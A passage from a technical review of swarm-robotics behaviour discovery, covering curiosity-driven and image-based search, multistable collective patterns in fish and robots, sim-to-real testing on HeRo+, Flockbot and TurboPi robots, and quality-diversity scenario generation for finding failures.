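With standard settings, the model's pictures were more recognizable than randomly chosen ones but hardly more varied. The model kept returning to the same pictures and published dozens of near-copies. Giving it a different personality for each session brought the scores close to the human ones. However, 10% to 20% of the pictures in these experiments were noisy patterns that Earle and colleagues could not interpret, and these seem to have inflated the score for variety of meaning. The ResNet18 scores had a similar problem, since they reflected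 differences that people did not find meaningful.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it focused even more on perfecting particular images. Using a model to select swarms would avoid human fatigue after twenty generations, but the model's preferences could narrow the search as much as a person's.

### Curiosity-driven search

Another group of methods sets its own goals within the behavior space. Falk, Roach and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity-driven search for novel non-equilibrium behaviors*, describe a simple version:

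1. The program runs simulations with random parameters and trains an autoencoder on the results.
2. It picks a random point in the autoencoder's embedding as the goal.
3. It finds the earlier simulation closest to that goal, changes its parameters slightly and runs the new version.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, retraining the autoencoder at intervals.

Because the goals are spread evenly over the embedding, the program often targets behaviors that random parameters rarely produce. Falk and colleagues tested it on groups of coupled oscillators, which behave somewhat like fireflies that adjust their flashing to one another. A standard measure of their synchrony uses the formula for polarization, with each oscillator's phase in place of a heading. In the simplest model, the oscillators fail to synchronize only in the small part of the tested range where the coupling between them is weak. The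 search concentrated on that part, while random sampling rarely reached it.

With three groups of oscillators and ten parameters, the search found a state that Falk and colleagues had not seen before. Each group was synchronized internally, but one drifted in and out of step with the other two.

They also replaced the trained autoencoder with a random linear projection, which multiplies the raw data by random numbers to produce a short list. In the simplest model, this worked better than the trained versions, so training is not always worthwhile if the raw data already separates the behaviors well. Swarm images may be harder to separate without training, since the untrained network in Mattson and Brown's comparison sorted behaviors much less accurately than the trained ones.

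*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar search that used hand-designed measures of an entire simulated ecosystem. Flow-Lenia is a version of Lenia that conserves matter and allows different rules in different places. The search covered significantly more of the behavior space than random sampling did.

They then selected a varied sample from the archive and reran it at six sizes and for seven lengths of time. Some of the larger runs formed coherent structures bigger than the entire original grid. Robot researchers could similarly map a small swarm with little computation, then rerun selected controllers with many more robots. Michel and colleagues also built a tool that lets scientists browse the archive and choose which regions to study next.

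### What image-based search could add for robots

ASAL works on any simulation that can be drawn as an image, which includes nearly all swarm simulators. Its ability to search for a described target may be the most useful part for robots. An engineer could type "robots blocking a doorway" and search for controllers that produce that behavior, without first designing a feature for blocked doorways. A general model might also recognize patterns absent from a swarm encoder's training data.

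However, a failed search would be hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues suspect that when ASAL could not match a phrase, the simulated system often could not produce the pattern. With robots, the search might also have missed the right controller, or CLIP might not have recognized a few dots beside a gap as robots blocking a doorway.

A single image also leaves out motion, so a revolving ring looks the same as a stationary one. Drawing the robots' recent paths would help, as would a video model, which Kumar and colleagues suggest as a next step. Like the usual motion features, images would still omit messages and weapon commands unless the researcher drew them in. CLIP's similarity measure also has no particular connection to danger. A robot that passes 5 cm from a person produces almost the same image as one that passes 50 cm away.

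None of these artificial-life studies used robots. The closest robotic equivalent is the 2025 search in which Mattson and colleagues used their video encoder. It found controllers for aggregation, cyclic pursuit and dispersal that also worked on real robots, but all three patterns were already known.

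## When one controller produces several collective behaviors

Brown and colleagues map each controller to one collective behavior in a given environment. But in many swarms, identical robots running the same controller in the same arena can settle into different patterns, depending on how they start and on small random disturbances. Physicists call this multistability. A map with one entry per controller leaves out the other patterns, however long the search runs.

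### Attractors and basins of attraction

An attractor is a pattern that a system moves toward and returns to after a small disturbance. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. For a ball on hilly ground, each valley floor is an attractor, and the slopes around it are its basin. Two numbers describe where the ball starts, but describing the starting state of 30 robots on a floor takes 90, because each robot has two coordinates and a heading.

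*A two-dimensional swarmalator model with higher-order interactions* (2025) studies swarmalators, simulated particles that move around and have an internal rhythm, like flashing fireflies. Under the same settings, particles that start widely spread stay disordered, while particles that start close together synchronize. A researcher who tried only one kind of start would find only one of the two outcomes.

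The result of running a controller is therefore a set of probabilities:

p(b | u, e, D)

This is the chance that controller u in environment e ends in behavior b when the starting states come from distribution D. Changing D can change the probabilities even though the robots stay the same.

Multistability also causes hysteresis, in which a swarm's behavior depends on its earlier settings as well as its current ones, and noise-driven switching, in which random disturbances eventually push the swarm from one basin into another.

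### A simulated school that depends on its past

In *Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (2002), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated 100 animals. Each animal moves away from very close neighbors, aligns with those in a middle zone and approaches those in an outer zone. Depending on the widths of the zones, the group forms a disordered swarm, a mill around an empty center, or one of two kinds of parallel group.

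To test for hysteresis, they widened the alignment zone in steps and then narrowed it again, running 2,000 time steps at each width. They repeated this 15 times.

| Outer radius of the alignment zone | While widening | While narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.5 | Disordered swarm | Disordered swarm |
| About 1.5 to 2.5 | Mill | Parallel group |
| Above about 2.5 | Parallel group | Parallel group |

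The group's arrangement preserves information about its past, even though no individual stores any memory of it. A search that always started from random headings would record a mill at a radius of 2, but an operator who applied the same settings to a swarm already moving in parallel would get parallel motion.

Chan and Kanso re-examined this model in *Noise-induced collective memory in schooling fish* (2026). They ran 300 simulations from random starts at each radius they tested. Every group milled at radii up to 2.8, and every group moved in parallel at 3.4 and above. At 3.1, about half the groups milled and the rest moved in parallel.

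They argue that the two patterns are not both lasting attractors, except at the crossover itself. Their simplified equation for the polarization P is

dP = rP(1 − P)dt + σdW

where r is how far the radius lies above the crossover and σdW is random noise. Without noise, P can stay at 0 (milling) or 1 (parallel motion) forever. But only one of these values withstands a disturbance: 0 when r is negative and 1 when r is positive. If the noise is weak, a group can remain in the unstable pattern for a long time, which looks like memory. In their simulations, a parallel group never returned to milling at the lowest of three noise levels, and at the highest level no mills formed at all.

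Chan and Kanso chose this equation because it reproduces the simulations. They did not derive it from the rules the fish follow, so their explanation is plausible but unproved. The explanation matters for testing because it predicts that a mill above the crossover is temporary, and a short run may end before the mill breaks up. If a swarm switches at a constant rate, the chance of seeing a switch in a run of length T is 1 − e^(−T/L), where L is the average time before a switch. For a swarm that switches after an hour on average, a 200-second run has a 5.4% chance of showing the switch.

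### Switching in real fish schools

The golden shiners that Tunstrøm and colleagues filmed for 56 minutes at a time switched patterns repeatedly.

| | 30 fish | 70 fish | 150 fish | 300 fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in parallel motion | 57% | 26% | 18% | 5% |
| Time milling | 3% | 18% | 36% | 45% |
| Switches per minute | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Longest mill | 17 s | 110 s | 708 s | 1,245 s |

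Crowding does not seem to explain the longer mills. When Tunstrøm and colleagues put 30 fish in a tank with a tenth of the area, the fish did not mill more. If robots behaved similarly, a map made with 30 of them could show milling as rare and be badly wrong for 300.

The schools often left a pattern and came back to it, as expected near an attractor. Of 4,119 departures that lasted more than a second, 47% ended in a different pattern. Some switches began when a school met the wall. Others began within the group, for example when the leading fish turned, saw the tail of the school and followed it, forming a mill.

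Unlike robots with a fixed controller, fish can change their own behavior. They swam more slowly in the disordered state, so switches into and out of it may reflect a change in each fish's behavior. Switches between milling and parallel motion are better evidence that one set of individual rules can support two patterns, because speed, density and local alignment changed little or not at all. *Dynamical order and many-body correlations in zebrafish* reports that three fish switch among all three patterns, so large groups are not necessary.

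### Robots that respond to old positions

Robots that share their positions by radio always act on slightly outdated information. Hindes, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Unstable oscillations and bistability in delay-coupled swarms*, a study led by the US Naval Research Laboratory, analyzed the effect of this delay. In their model, robot i moves according to

m r̈ᵢ = (α − β|ṙᵢ|²)ṙᵢ + (a/(N − 1)) Σ (rⱼ(t − τ) − rᵢ) + noise

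where rᵢ is its position, m is its mass and each dot means a rate of change. The first term on the right drives the robot toward a preferred speed. The second pulls it, with strength a, toward where each of the other robots was τ seconds ago.

Such a swarm typically settles into one of two patterns. In the ring state, the robots spread out around a circle with a stationary center. In the rotating state, they bunch together and travel around a circle as a group. Both patterns are possible when m, α, β and a all equal 1 and the delay is 2.6. For these values, the formulas of Hindes and colleagues give a radius of 1 for the ring and about 0.83 for the bunch's path.

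Calculations gave the range of delays and attraction strengths over which each pattern survives a small disturbance, and the two ranges overlap. Simulations tested this by starting 600 robots in one of the patterns, with tiny errors, to see whether the pattern recovered. The results closely matched the calculations. Earlier approximations, which followed only the swarm's center of mass, had missed the overlap.

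This kind of analysis shows which patterns can last, but not how likely each is from a given start. Schwartz, Edwards and Hindes (2021), in *Interacting Swarm Sensing and Stabilization*, studied two swarms that collide and then flock together, mill or scatter. They call determining whether a given start leads to milling "a hard problem in general". Instead, they calculated the weakest attraction that can sustain a mill after a collision, which does not depend on the exact start. Flocks moving twice as fast need four times as much attraction.

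Noise can also change the pattern in a way that lasts after the noise falls. In simulations for *Coherent Pattern Prediction in Swarms of Delay-Coupled Agents* (2012), a swarm left the ring for the rotating state when the noise level rose from 0.24 to 0.26, and it stayed there even when the noise fell to 0.02. Only a burst of noise at level 1, followed by a sudden drop to 0.05, brought the ring back. *Noise Induced Pattern Switching in Randomly Distributed Delayed Swarm Patterns* (2012) describes swarms that remain in the ring for some time before noise moves them to the rotating state. An operator could therefore see the correct behavior for a while, then lose it after a disturbance and not regain it when the disturbance ends.

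Edwards, deZonia and colleagues (2020), in *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments*, tested the model with real vehicles that interacted with simulated ones. One experiment used a quadcopter and 49 simulated robots, and another used three small boats and 12 simulated robots. Both produced the ring, the rotating state and switches between them as the delay increased. From three similar starts, the swarm switched out of the ring at delays of 4.81, 3.5 and 4.0 seconds. Edwards and colleagues attribute this variation to differences in the starting arrangement and in how the swarm then developed.

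The experiments show that the patterns can persist under some real vehicle dynamics and, with the boats, collision avoidance. They are weaker evidence about fully physical swarms because a computer supplied the positions and imposed the delay, and most of the robots were simulated. The quadcopter's built-in acceleration limits also kept it from joining the bunch in the rotating state.

### Ten robots that alternate between patterns

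In *Visual collective behaviors on spherical robots*, Castro, Eloy and Ruffier (2025) used ten real robots, each a rolling ball 7 cm across. An overhead camera tracked them, and a computer calculated what each robot would see and sent it a heading. Each robot's controller used only that robot's simulated view, which included a virtual beacon in the middle of the arena that kept the group away from the walls.

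Castro and colleagues varied the strengths of attraction and alignment and ran each setting five times for 240 seconds. Some settings produced disordered motion, some produced milling, and others made the robots alternate between milling and moving in parallel. The parallel motion never lasted because the beacon made the robots turn back toward the center.

In simulation, this depended heavily on details of the robots and their surroundings. The original model alternated between behaviors when attraction and alignment were both strong. Adding collision avoidance removed the alternation, and then adding the beacon eliminated lasting parallel motion. When Castro and colleagues also included the real system's delay of about 0.6 seconds, alternation reappeared at some settings. Without the delay, a simulator could have produced a single, stable behavior at those settings.

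Alternation may also be less safe than milling. In one sample recording of each pattern, the robots spent 36% of the time in collisions while alternating and 30% while milling. In simulation, the figures were 21% and 6%. These robots move at only 14 cm per second, but faster ones could do damage.

### Conditions under which a fixed controller mills

*Indirect Swarm Control* (Vega, Mattson and colleagues, 2023) keeps one controller fixed and varies other properties of the swarm. Each robot drives forward at speed v and has a one-bit sensor that covers a cone with range γ and angle φ. It turns one way at rate ω if it sees another robot and the other way at the same rate if it doesn't.

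By varying these four quantities and the number of robots N, Vega and colleagues found six behaviors: a steady mill, a pulsing circle, an ellipse, a circle that repeatedly collapses and re-forms, disorganized movement, and separate groups. They also proved that a perfect mill can persist if

φ = 2π/N and v/ω ≤ γ/(2 sin(π/N))

The robots then sit at the corners of a regular polygon, and the radius of the mill is γ/(2 sin(π/N)). For example, six robots with a range of 1.1 m need a viewing angle of 60 degrees and form a mill with a radius of 1.1 m. A single robot drives in a circle of radius v/ω, which must not be larger than the radius of the mill.

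The proof covers robots that are already in a perfect mill and does not show that they will reach it from other starting arrangements. In simulations with more general starts, many swarms formed the mill, but in rare cases near the limit the mill eventually broke up. The conditions are also stricter than necessary. Nine real robots with a viewing angle of only 12 degrees formed a good circle, although the formula requires 40.

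In the 2025 work on "analytical swarm chemistry", Vega and colleagues looked for ranges of settings that reliably produce a behavior. They simulated each combination of settings ten times and drew phase diagrams, which use shading to show how often the behavior occurred. When they varied the number of robots and the viewing angle, milling appeared only in a narrow band. Diffusion, in which the robots spread out evenly, was much more dependable and worked at every speed and turning rate shown. Its controller makes a robot reverse in a straight line when it sees another robot and turn on the spot otherwise.

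Real robots followed the same pattern. A group of eight spread out in every trial, and a group of six milled. With seven robots, the circle slowly broke apart, although the simulator had predicted a stable mill.

Even if all ten runs at a setting in the diagrams produce milling, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The diagrams in the 2023 study also never showed the pulsing and collapsing circles, which Vega and colleagues knew were possible. These behaviors need very specific starting conditions, whereas every run for the diagrams began with the robots linked by a chain of neighbors within sensor range.

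### How many runs it takes to see a rare state

If a controller ends in a certain state with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a state that occurs in 5% of runs, the chance of missing it in ten runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a researcher needs 59 runs.

| How often the state occurs | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
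|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Running 59 simulations of each of 10,000 controllers would take 590,000 simulations. A search can avoid some of these because similar controllers can often produce the same alternative behaviors, so a lucky run of any one of them can add the rare behavior to the map. But the map then lists that behavior under a controller that usually does something else, and the other controllers' entries don't show that they can produce it too.

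The table applies only to starting conditions drawn the same way as those in the tests. If a state arises only from other starting conditions, these tests will not reveal it, however many runs they include.

### Averages that describe no real behavior

Many searches average the descriptor over several runs to reduce noise. If a controller has two attractors, the average can fall between them. Suppose a controller mills in five of ten runs, with a polarization of 0.1 and a rotation of 0.9, and moves in parallel in the other five, with the values reversed. Both measures then average 0.5, which describes neither pattern. MAP-Elites would store the controller in a cell for a behavior it never produced. Novelty search might even favor it, because few steady swarms have descriptors in that region.

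The direction of rotation causes a similar problem. The fish that Tunstrøm and colleagues studied milled clockwise and counterclockwise equally often. If a robot swarm did the same, its signed group rotation would average to zero, as if it never rotated.

Averaging can also hide a rare state. If 19 runs end in a cluster with a scatter of 0.1 and one ends in dispersal with a scatter of 0.9, the average is 0.14, which looks like a slightly loose cluster. The median is 0.1, which matches a real outcome but gives no sign of the dispersal.

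Averaging over time can mislead in the same way. Castro and colleagues call a flock disordered if its polarization and rotation are both below 0.5. Suppose a flock moves in parallel 45% of the time, with a polarization of 0.9 and a rotation of 0.1, and mills the rest of the time, with values of 0.1 and 0.8. Its averages are 0.46 and 0.485, so the rule would classify it as disordered even though it was orderly throughout.

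### Recording and finding the alternatives

The simplest remedy is to store the descriptor of every run. Chan and Kanso plotted histograms of their runs near the crossover, and each histogram had two separate peaks, which an average would have hidden. If a swarm alternates between behaviors within a run, the program also has to store how the descriptor changes over time.

A program can then cluster each controller's runs and record the share that falls in each cluster. Shea and Stark (2025) took a similar approach in *Emergent collective behavior of cohesive, aligning particles*, simulating 1,000 particles that turn toward their neighbors and align with them. They plotted each run as a point by its polarization and average cluster size, and the points fell into five groups. One group contained two worm-shaped patterns, one that kept moving as a single worm and another that rotated and sometimes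 reversed direction. Shea and Stark needed measures of movement over time to tell these apart, so clustering can still merge different outcomes if the descriptor gives them similar values.

With such records, a map could list a controller as, for example, "milling 90%, dispersal 10%", along with the number of runs and the types of starting conditions. An operator could then choose controllers with only one known outcome, and a safety engineer could look for controllers that behave dangerously in a minority of runs.

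Storing more about each run does not help if all the runs start in the same basin, so researchers also need to vary the starting conditions. For each setting, Shea and Stark used four runs that started with randomly oriented particles on a regular grid. They also started runs from a tight cluster with every particle facing the center, a cluster with random headings, and a worm that had already formed. Hindes and colleagues' check similarly starts the swarm in a known pattern to see whether the pattern can last, even if random starts almost never reach it. A researcher could start every controller from each pattern already in the archive, and gradually raise and lower a setting to look for hysteresis.

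This method finds only alternatives that resemble known patterns. To find unfamiliar ones, an evolutionary algorithm could treat the robots' starting positions and headings as the genome and reward starts that lead a fixed controller to a new outcome. Other searches vary the surroundings in a similar way. Random sampling is a poor substitute when very few starts lead to an outcome. For example, it would almost never produce the locked arrangement that Steinberg and Solovey described for the aggregation controller, although an engineer who knows the geometry can set it up directly.

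## Testing discovered behaviors on real robots

Nearly all the searches described so far produced behaviors that were tested only in simulation. The reality gap is the difference between what a controller does in simulation and what it does on real robots. In a swarm, each robot reacts to the others, so a small error in simulated sensing or motion can spread and change the behavior of the whole swarm.

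### Why searches find a simulator's errors

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how evolutionary searches often find and amplify small flaws in simulated physics. One simulator calculated motion with a simple method that worked well for typical movements, but the virtual creatures evolved to move in ways that exploited its errors. After the researchers fixed the flaws, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

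Novelty search favors any simulator error that changes the behavior descriptor, whereas a search for performance favors only errors that raise the fitness score. If a physically impossible movement is unlike anything else in the archive, the controller that produces it scores high for novelty and leaves many descendants.

An inaccurate simulator can also hide behaviors that real robots could produce. If simulated robots jam whenever they touch, but real ones can push past each other, the search will miss patterns that involve contact. Tests on real robots expose behaviors that occur only in simulation, but missed behaviors are harder to notice because the search provides no controller to test.

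### Adjusting the robots and the simulator

In 2025, Mattson and colleagues put behaviors discovered by this kind of search onto a real swarm, which they describe as a first. They used the HeRo, a small 3D-printed robot with two wheels, and gave it a one-bit sensor. Each controller is defined by four numbers, a forward speed and a turning rate for each of the two sensor readings.

The researchers first tried known cyclic pursuit controllers on the robots. Whenever the results differed from the simulator's, they modified either the robots or the simulator, depending on which was easier to change.

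| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Robots that hit another robot's wheels got stuck and caused pile-ups. | A bump shield around each robot |
| The infrared sensor saw no farther than 25 cm and missed half the robots at that distance. | A laser sensor with a range of up to 2 m |
| The sensors that track wheel rotation often misread. | A more direct connection to the wheels |
| At top speed (20 cm/s and 3 radians/s), robots reacted too late to what they sensed. | Limits of 9 cm/s and 1.6 radians/s |
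| Simulated robots slid along walls and one another without friction. | Friction adjusted until simulated collisions looked like real ones |

The improved robot, the HeRo+, costs about $80. The geometry explains the pile-ups. According to the ring formula for line-of-sight sensors, eight robots form a ring with less than a third of a robot's width between neighbors.

### Training the video encoder

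Mattson and colleagues simulated 6,000 random controllers for 60 seconds each and used the videos to train an encoder without human labels. The encoder, a ResNet18 network already trained on ordinary images, converted three small grayscale frames from the last 30 seconds of a run into an embedding of 512 numbers. They used contrastive training to make it give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same video. The alterations included rotating and mirroring, which makes the encoder more likely to treat clockwise and counterclockwise rings as the same behavior.

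They then tested the encoder on 500 labeled videos. The table shows how often each descriptor placed two examples of the same behavior closer to each other than to an example of a different behavior.

| Behavior | Five hand-made features | Learned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic pursuit | 54% | 70% |
| Aggregation | 75% | 75% |
| Dispersal | 67% | 72% |

The hand-made features confused dispersal with disordered swarms 27% of the time, compared with 19% for the encoder. The encoder also did better in novelty search. Each search simulated 50 controllers in each of 100 generations, then sorted the 5,000 results into ten clusters with k-medoids. Three searches with the encoder found an average of 2.6 patterns, while three with the hand-made features found an average of 1.6 and never found dispersal.

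Brown and colleagues had found dispersal with the same five features, but they used 30 robots in a much roomier arena. The features may therefore be adequate for one swarm but not another.

### Results on eight robots

The six searches produced 60 cluster representatives, of which 30 showed a recognizable pattern. Mattson and colleagues ran these 30 controllers on eight HeRo+ robots in a flat 170 by 142 cm arena, copying the simulated starting positions as closely as they could. Without any changes, 27 of the 30 controllers reproduced their pattern within three attempts. The three failures all came from searches with the hand-made features.

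The paper gives the first-attempt success rate as "70% (20)", but 20 of 30 controllers is 67%, and 70% would be 21.

The first-attempt success rate measures reliability better than the rate within three attempts, because a controller that works only half the time has an 87.5% chance of working at least once in three tries. The 27 successes therefore show that the patterns can occur on these robots, but not that they occur reliably.

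The researchers also judged success by looking at the overall pattern. They did not measure how closely each robot followed its simulated path or report descriptors for the real runs. Some patterns can be tested numerically. Vega and colleagues, for example, set a limit on how far a ring may depart from a perfect circle. Researchers could also feed overhead video of the real robots to the encoder and check whether a run landed near its simulated position in the behavior space.

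### What happened without calibration

For comparison, Mattson and colleagues ran three more searches with the learned encoder in the original simulator. They kept the robot's dimensions and top speeds but left out the measured friction, the lower speed limits and the bump shield. By their count, these searches found 18 controllers that produced a pattern. On real robots, four of them worked on the first attempt and five within three attempts.

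Their detailed results list only 17 controllers. The table compares them with the 15 that the same encoder found in the calibrated simulator.

| Pattern | Worked, uncalibrated simulator | Worked, calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 1 of 5 | 6 of 6 |
| Cyclic pursuit | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Dispersal | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |
| Milling | 0 of 3 | None found |
| Wall following | 0 of 3 | None found |

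Besides removing two patterns from the map, calibration made controllers for the other three more likely to work on real robots. For these three patterns, which both simulators produced, all 15 controllers from the calibrated simulator worked, compared with only 5 of 11 from the uncalibrated one. Two controllers for the same pattern can differ in how much they depend on a simulator's errors. The comparison removed nearly all the corrections at once, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

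Wall following failed on the real robots because of friction. In the original simulator, a robot that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, which the real robots could not do. They also could not steer along the walls, because the walls were only 5 cm high, below the sensor's line of sight. Brown and colleagues had discovered wall following in an arena with frictionless walls, so their result may have depended on the same assumption.

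Milling failed because it led to many head-on collisions. Simulated robots slipped past each other and kept circling, but real ones got stuck.

Mattson and colleagues conclude that these two behaviors are artifacts of the simulator and that HeRo+ robots cannot produce them. The explanation is convincing for the six controllers they tried. But six failures and three searches cannot rule out every controller, and the uncalibrated controllers could use speeds at which the sensors were unreliable. A slower or more widely spaced form of milling might still work.

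### Rings on other robots

A group at George Mason University has repeatedly produced what it calls milling on real robots. This "milling" is the even ring that Mattson and colleagues call cyclic pursuit, which their HeRo+ robots also formed. The HeRo+ robots failed to form a looser kind of circling, in which robots keep getting in one another's way, so the two groups' results don't conflict.

In *Simulate Less, Expect More*, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure that the HeRo+ study later adapted. They measured a few robots, built a simple simulator from the measurements, and used it to choose which experiments to run. They made the simulated robots slightly worse than the real ones instead of making the simulator as realistic as possible. They reasoned that a pattern that forms under harsher conditions should also form on the real robots.

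The main robot was the Flockbot, which is 15 cm across and has an infrared sensor. Robots set to drive at 25 mm/s drove at about 22 mm/s, each at a slightly different speed. The sensor falsely detected a robot 5% to 8% of the time, and each robot took a new reading every 130 milliseconds. The simulated robots had a wider spread of speeds and a smaller detection area than the real ones.

Nine real Flockbots formed a ring on the first full attempt, driving at 0.15 m/s and turning at 0.75 radians per second. The number of robots and both speeds were chosen from simulations in which the robots started near one another and faced away from the center. Robots that started too close together tended to collide, and robots scattered at random often circled alone without seeing another.

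The group later tested rings and even spreading on TurboPi robots, which use cameras to detect green balls mounted on one another. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* that both patterns worked within the first few attempts.

Several differences between these robots affect which patterns they can form:

- **Sensing:** A TurboPi's camera covers a cone of about 49 degrees, so a small wobble need not take the robot ahead out of view. The HeRo+ looks along a narrow line and loses its neighbor more easily. Reaction time matters as well. With the settings for the ring, a Flockbot turns almost 6 degrees between readings and a TurboPi about 1 degree.
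- **Collisions:** A Flockbot stops if it runs into a robot in front of it, but a push from another direction has little effect. Robots in a well-formed ring all travel the same way around, so head-on collisions are mainly a danger while the ring is forming. In loose milling they continue.
- **Friction:** This matters most for patterns that require constant contact, such as sliding along a wall. Dispersal needs little contact, which may be why it worked even without calibration.

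### The same code on three kinds of robot

In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how much a behavior depends on the robot. For a series of public performances, they ran the same code on tabletop robots, small drones and human-scale ground robots with arms. They recorded each behavior three times on each kind of robot, using groups of four to six robots. These robots are more capable than one-bit robots because they act on estimates of one another's positions.

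In "Pursuit", the robots chase one another around a circle. In "Fireworks", they repeatedly move outward and return.

| | Tabletop robots | Ground robots | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit: typical distance from the center | 0.11 m | 1.4 m | 1.6 m |
| Pursuit: time per lap | 7.9 s | 58 s | 101 s |
| Pursuit: rotation after settling (maximum 1) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.50–0.51 |
| Fireworks: length of a cycle | 12.0 s | 7.6 s | 26.9 s |

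Both behaviors kept their basic form on all three robots, but the measurements varied widely between robots. The drones' rotation was too low to count as milling under the thresholds that Tunstrøm and colleagues used for fish, which require a rotation above 0.65. A map that divides rotation into cells could easily put the same code in different cells for different robots.

Much of the difference in Fireworks arose because the code counts control steps to decide when to change direction. A cycle took about 158 steps on both the drones and the ground robots, but the ground robots ran 21 steps per second and the drones 5.9, so the drones' cycle lasted about 3.5 times as long.

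The choice of descriptor also mattered. Fireworks looked no more orderly than chance on the standard measures of alignment and rotation, so Imran and colleagues needed a measure of movement toward and away from the center to detect it.

These results and the HeRo+ study largely support the view that a behavior map is specific to a particular robot and simulator. Changing only the simulator altered the list of patterns for the HeRo+, and changing only the robot altered the measurements for Pursuit and Fireworks. The simplest types of pattern seem to carry over better than individual controllers or positions on the map, since rings formed on every robot discussed here. None of these studies systematically varied the arena, and Mattson and colleagues leave its effect to future work. The swarms were also small, so the results do not show whether calibration on eight robots would be good enough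 for a hundred.

### Behaviors that a simulator hides

The George Mason group's conservative simulator did miss some behavior. After the first success with Flockbots, Vega and colleagues tested a range of speeds and turning rates in nine experiments on real robots. Five matched the simulator's predictions, and in the other four the robots formed a ring more easily than predicted.

This is acceptable for finding settings that work, because the errors are on the cautious side, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the robots will not do. The group had earlier rejected two other kinds of robot, one a lighter-than-air craft, because their simulated versions produced no useful pattern, and concluded that the real ones "never stood a chance". The four unexpected rings give reason to doubt that conclusion.

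A simulator can also predict behaviors that real robots fail to produce. The one that wrongly predicted a stable ring of seven TurboPis treated their sensing as continuous, although real robots take separate readings. Vega and colleagues conclude that it needs to capture the robots' imperfections better. But adding extra noise to a simulator could make some patterns look easier to form than they are, because random sensor errors can help a swarm, as they did in Daymude and colleagues' simulations of gathering on a grid.

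Vega and colleagues found one pattern because of a faulty robot. During a ring experiment, one TurboPi kept failing to see the robot ahead and drifting inward, which broke up the ring. The group returned to the simulator and gave one robot a different controller, which made it spin in place whenever it saw nothing. That robot settled in the middle while the others circled it, forming a bull's-eye. The effect depended on errors in sensing and movement, so a simulator with identical, perfect robots would not have produced it. The group then reproduced the pattern on real robots.

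The HeRo+ study had no comparable way to find behaviors that exist only on hardware. Mattson and colleagues deployed only the 30 controllers that formed a pattern in simulation. The other 30 representatives looked disordered in simulation, and running them on the robots would have been an easy first check for patterns the simulator did not produce.

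## Searching for revealing environments and scenarios

Most of the searches described so far vary the controller and keep its surroundings the same. Once an engineer has chosen a controller, it becomes useful to keep it fixed and vary the conditions to find out where it fails. A scenario is one complete set of conditions, which can include the layout of the site, the robots' starting positions and faults, the weather, and the behavior of other robots or people nearby.

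### The search loop

Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, reviews methods that search for scenarios much as MAP-Elites searches for controllers. A scenario generator makes a slightly changed copy of a stored scenario, the program simulates the fixed controller in it, and an archive keeps one scenario for each cell of a map. Three parts of the loop are different:

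- **Validity check:** before the simulation, the program rejects or repairs scenarios that could not exist, such as one with an obstacle on top of a robot.
- **Failure score:** this replaces fitness and is higher for worse performance, so each cell keeps the worst scenario found.
- **Scenario descriptor:** the numbers that place a scenario on the map can describe the conditions or what happened during the run.

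The program tries to maximize the QD-score, with failure in the place of quality.

Suppose 20 robots have to search a hall, and the failure score is the percentage of the floor they miss. The engineer counts any score above 20% as a failure. The map's two dimensions are the share of the floor covered by obstacles and the number of robots that break down.

The program picks a stored scenario with 12% obstacles and four lost robots, in which the swarm missed 22% of the floor. It adds some obstacles, and one lands on a robot, so the validity check shifts it aside. Obstacles now cover 15% of the floor, and the swarm misses 28%. Both scenarios belong in the same cell, so the new one replaces the old one. After many rounds, the worst scores found might be:

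| | 0–10% obstacles | 10–20% | 20–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 robots lost | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| 3–5 robots lost | 11 | 28 | 41 |
| 6–8 robots lost | 19 | 45 | 63 |

The map shows that failures begin at a lower obstacle density once the swarm has lost three robots. The engineer can also replay the stored scenario from any cell to look for the cause.

### Random testing and the single worst case

Two simpler ways to look for failures are to test random scenarios and to use an optimizer to find the worst one. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) compares both with MAP-Elites. In its simulation, a user steers a robot arm with a joystick toward a bottle, while the robot predicts which bottle the user wants and helps. Each scenario sets the positions of the bottles and the errors in the user's steering. The failure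 score is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, capped at 10 seconds.

The worst-case search used CMA-ES, an optimizer that samples scenarios from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches that distribution toward the highest scores. Each method simulated 10,000 scenarios in each of five trials. The table shows the average coverage.

| Dimensions of the map | Random testing | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
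|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles; how directly the user steers to the goal | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance between two bottles; size of the steering errors | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| The same, with three bottles | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

Random testing did poorly because random parameters tend to produce similar descriptors, and the same happens with swarms. If a tester places 30 robots at random on a square floor 10 m wide, their average squared distance from the middle is between about 13 and 21 m² about 95% of the time, so random tests would practically never start with all the robots bunched in the middle.

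Fontaine and Nikolaidis had little interest in the single worst scenario, in which the user might push the joystick the wrong way throughout. Such a scenario is easy to find and unlikely to occur, and it does not show how much error the arm can tolerate.

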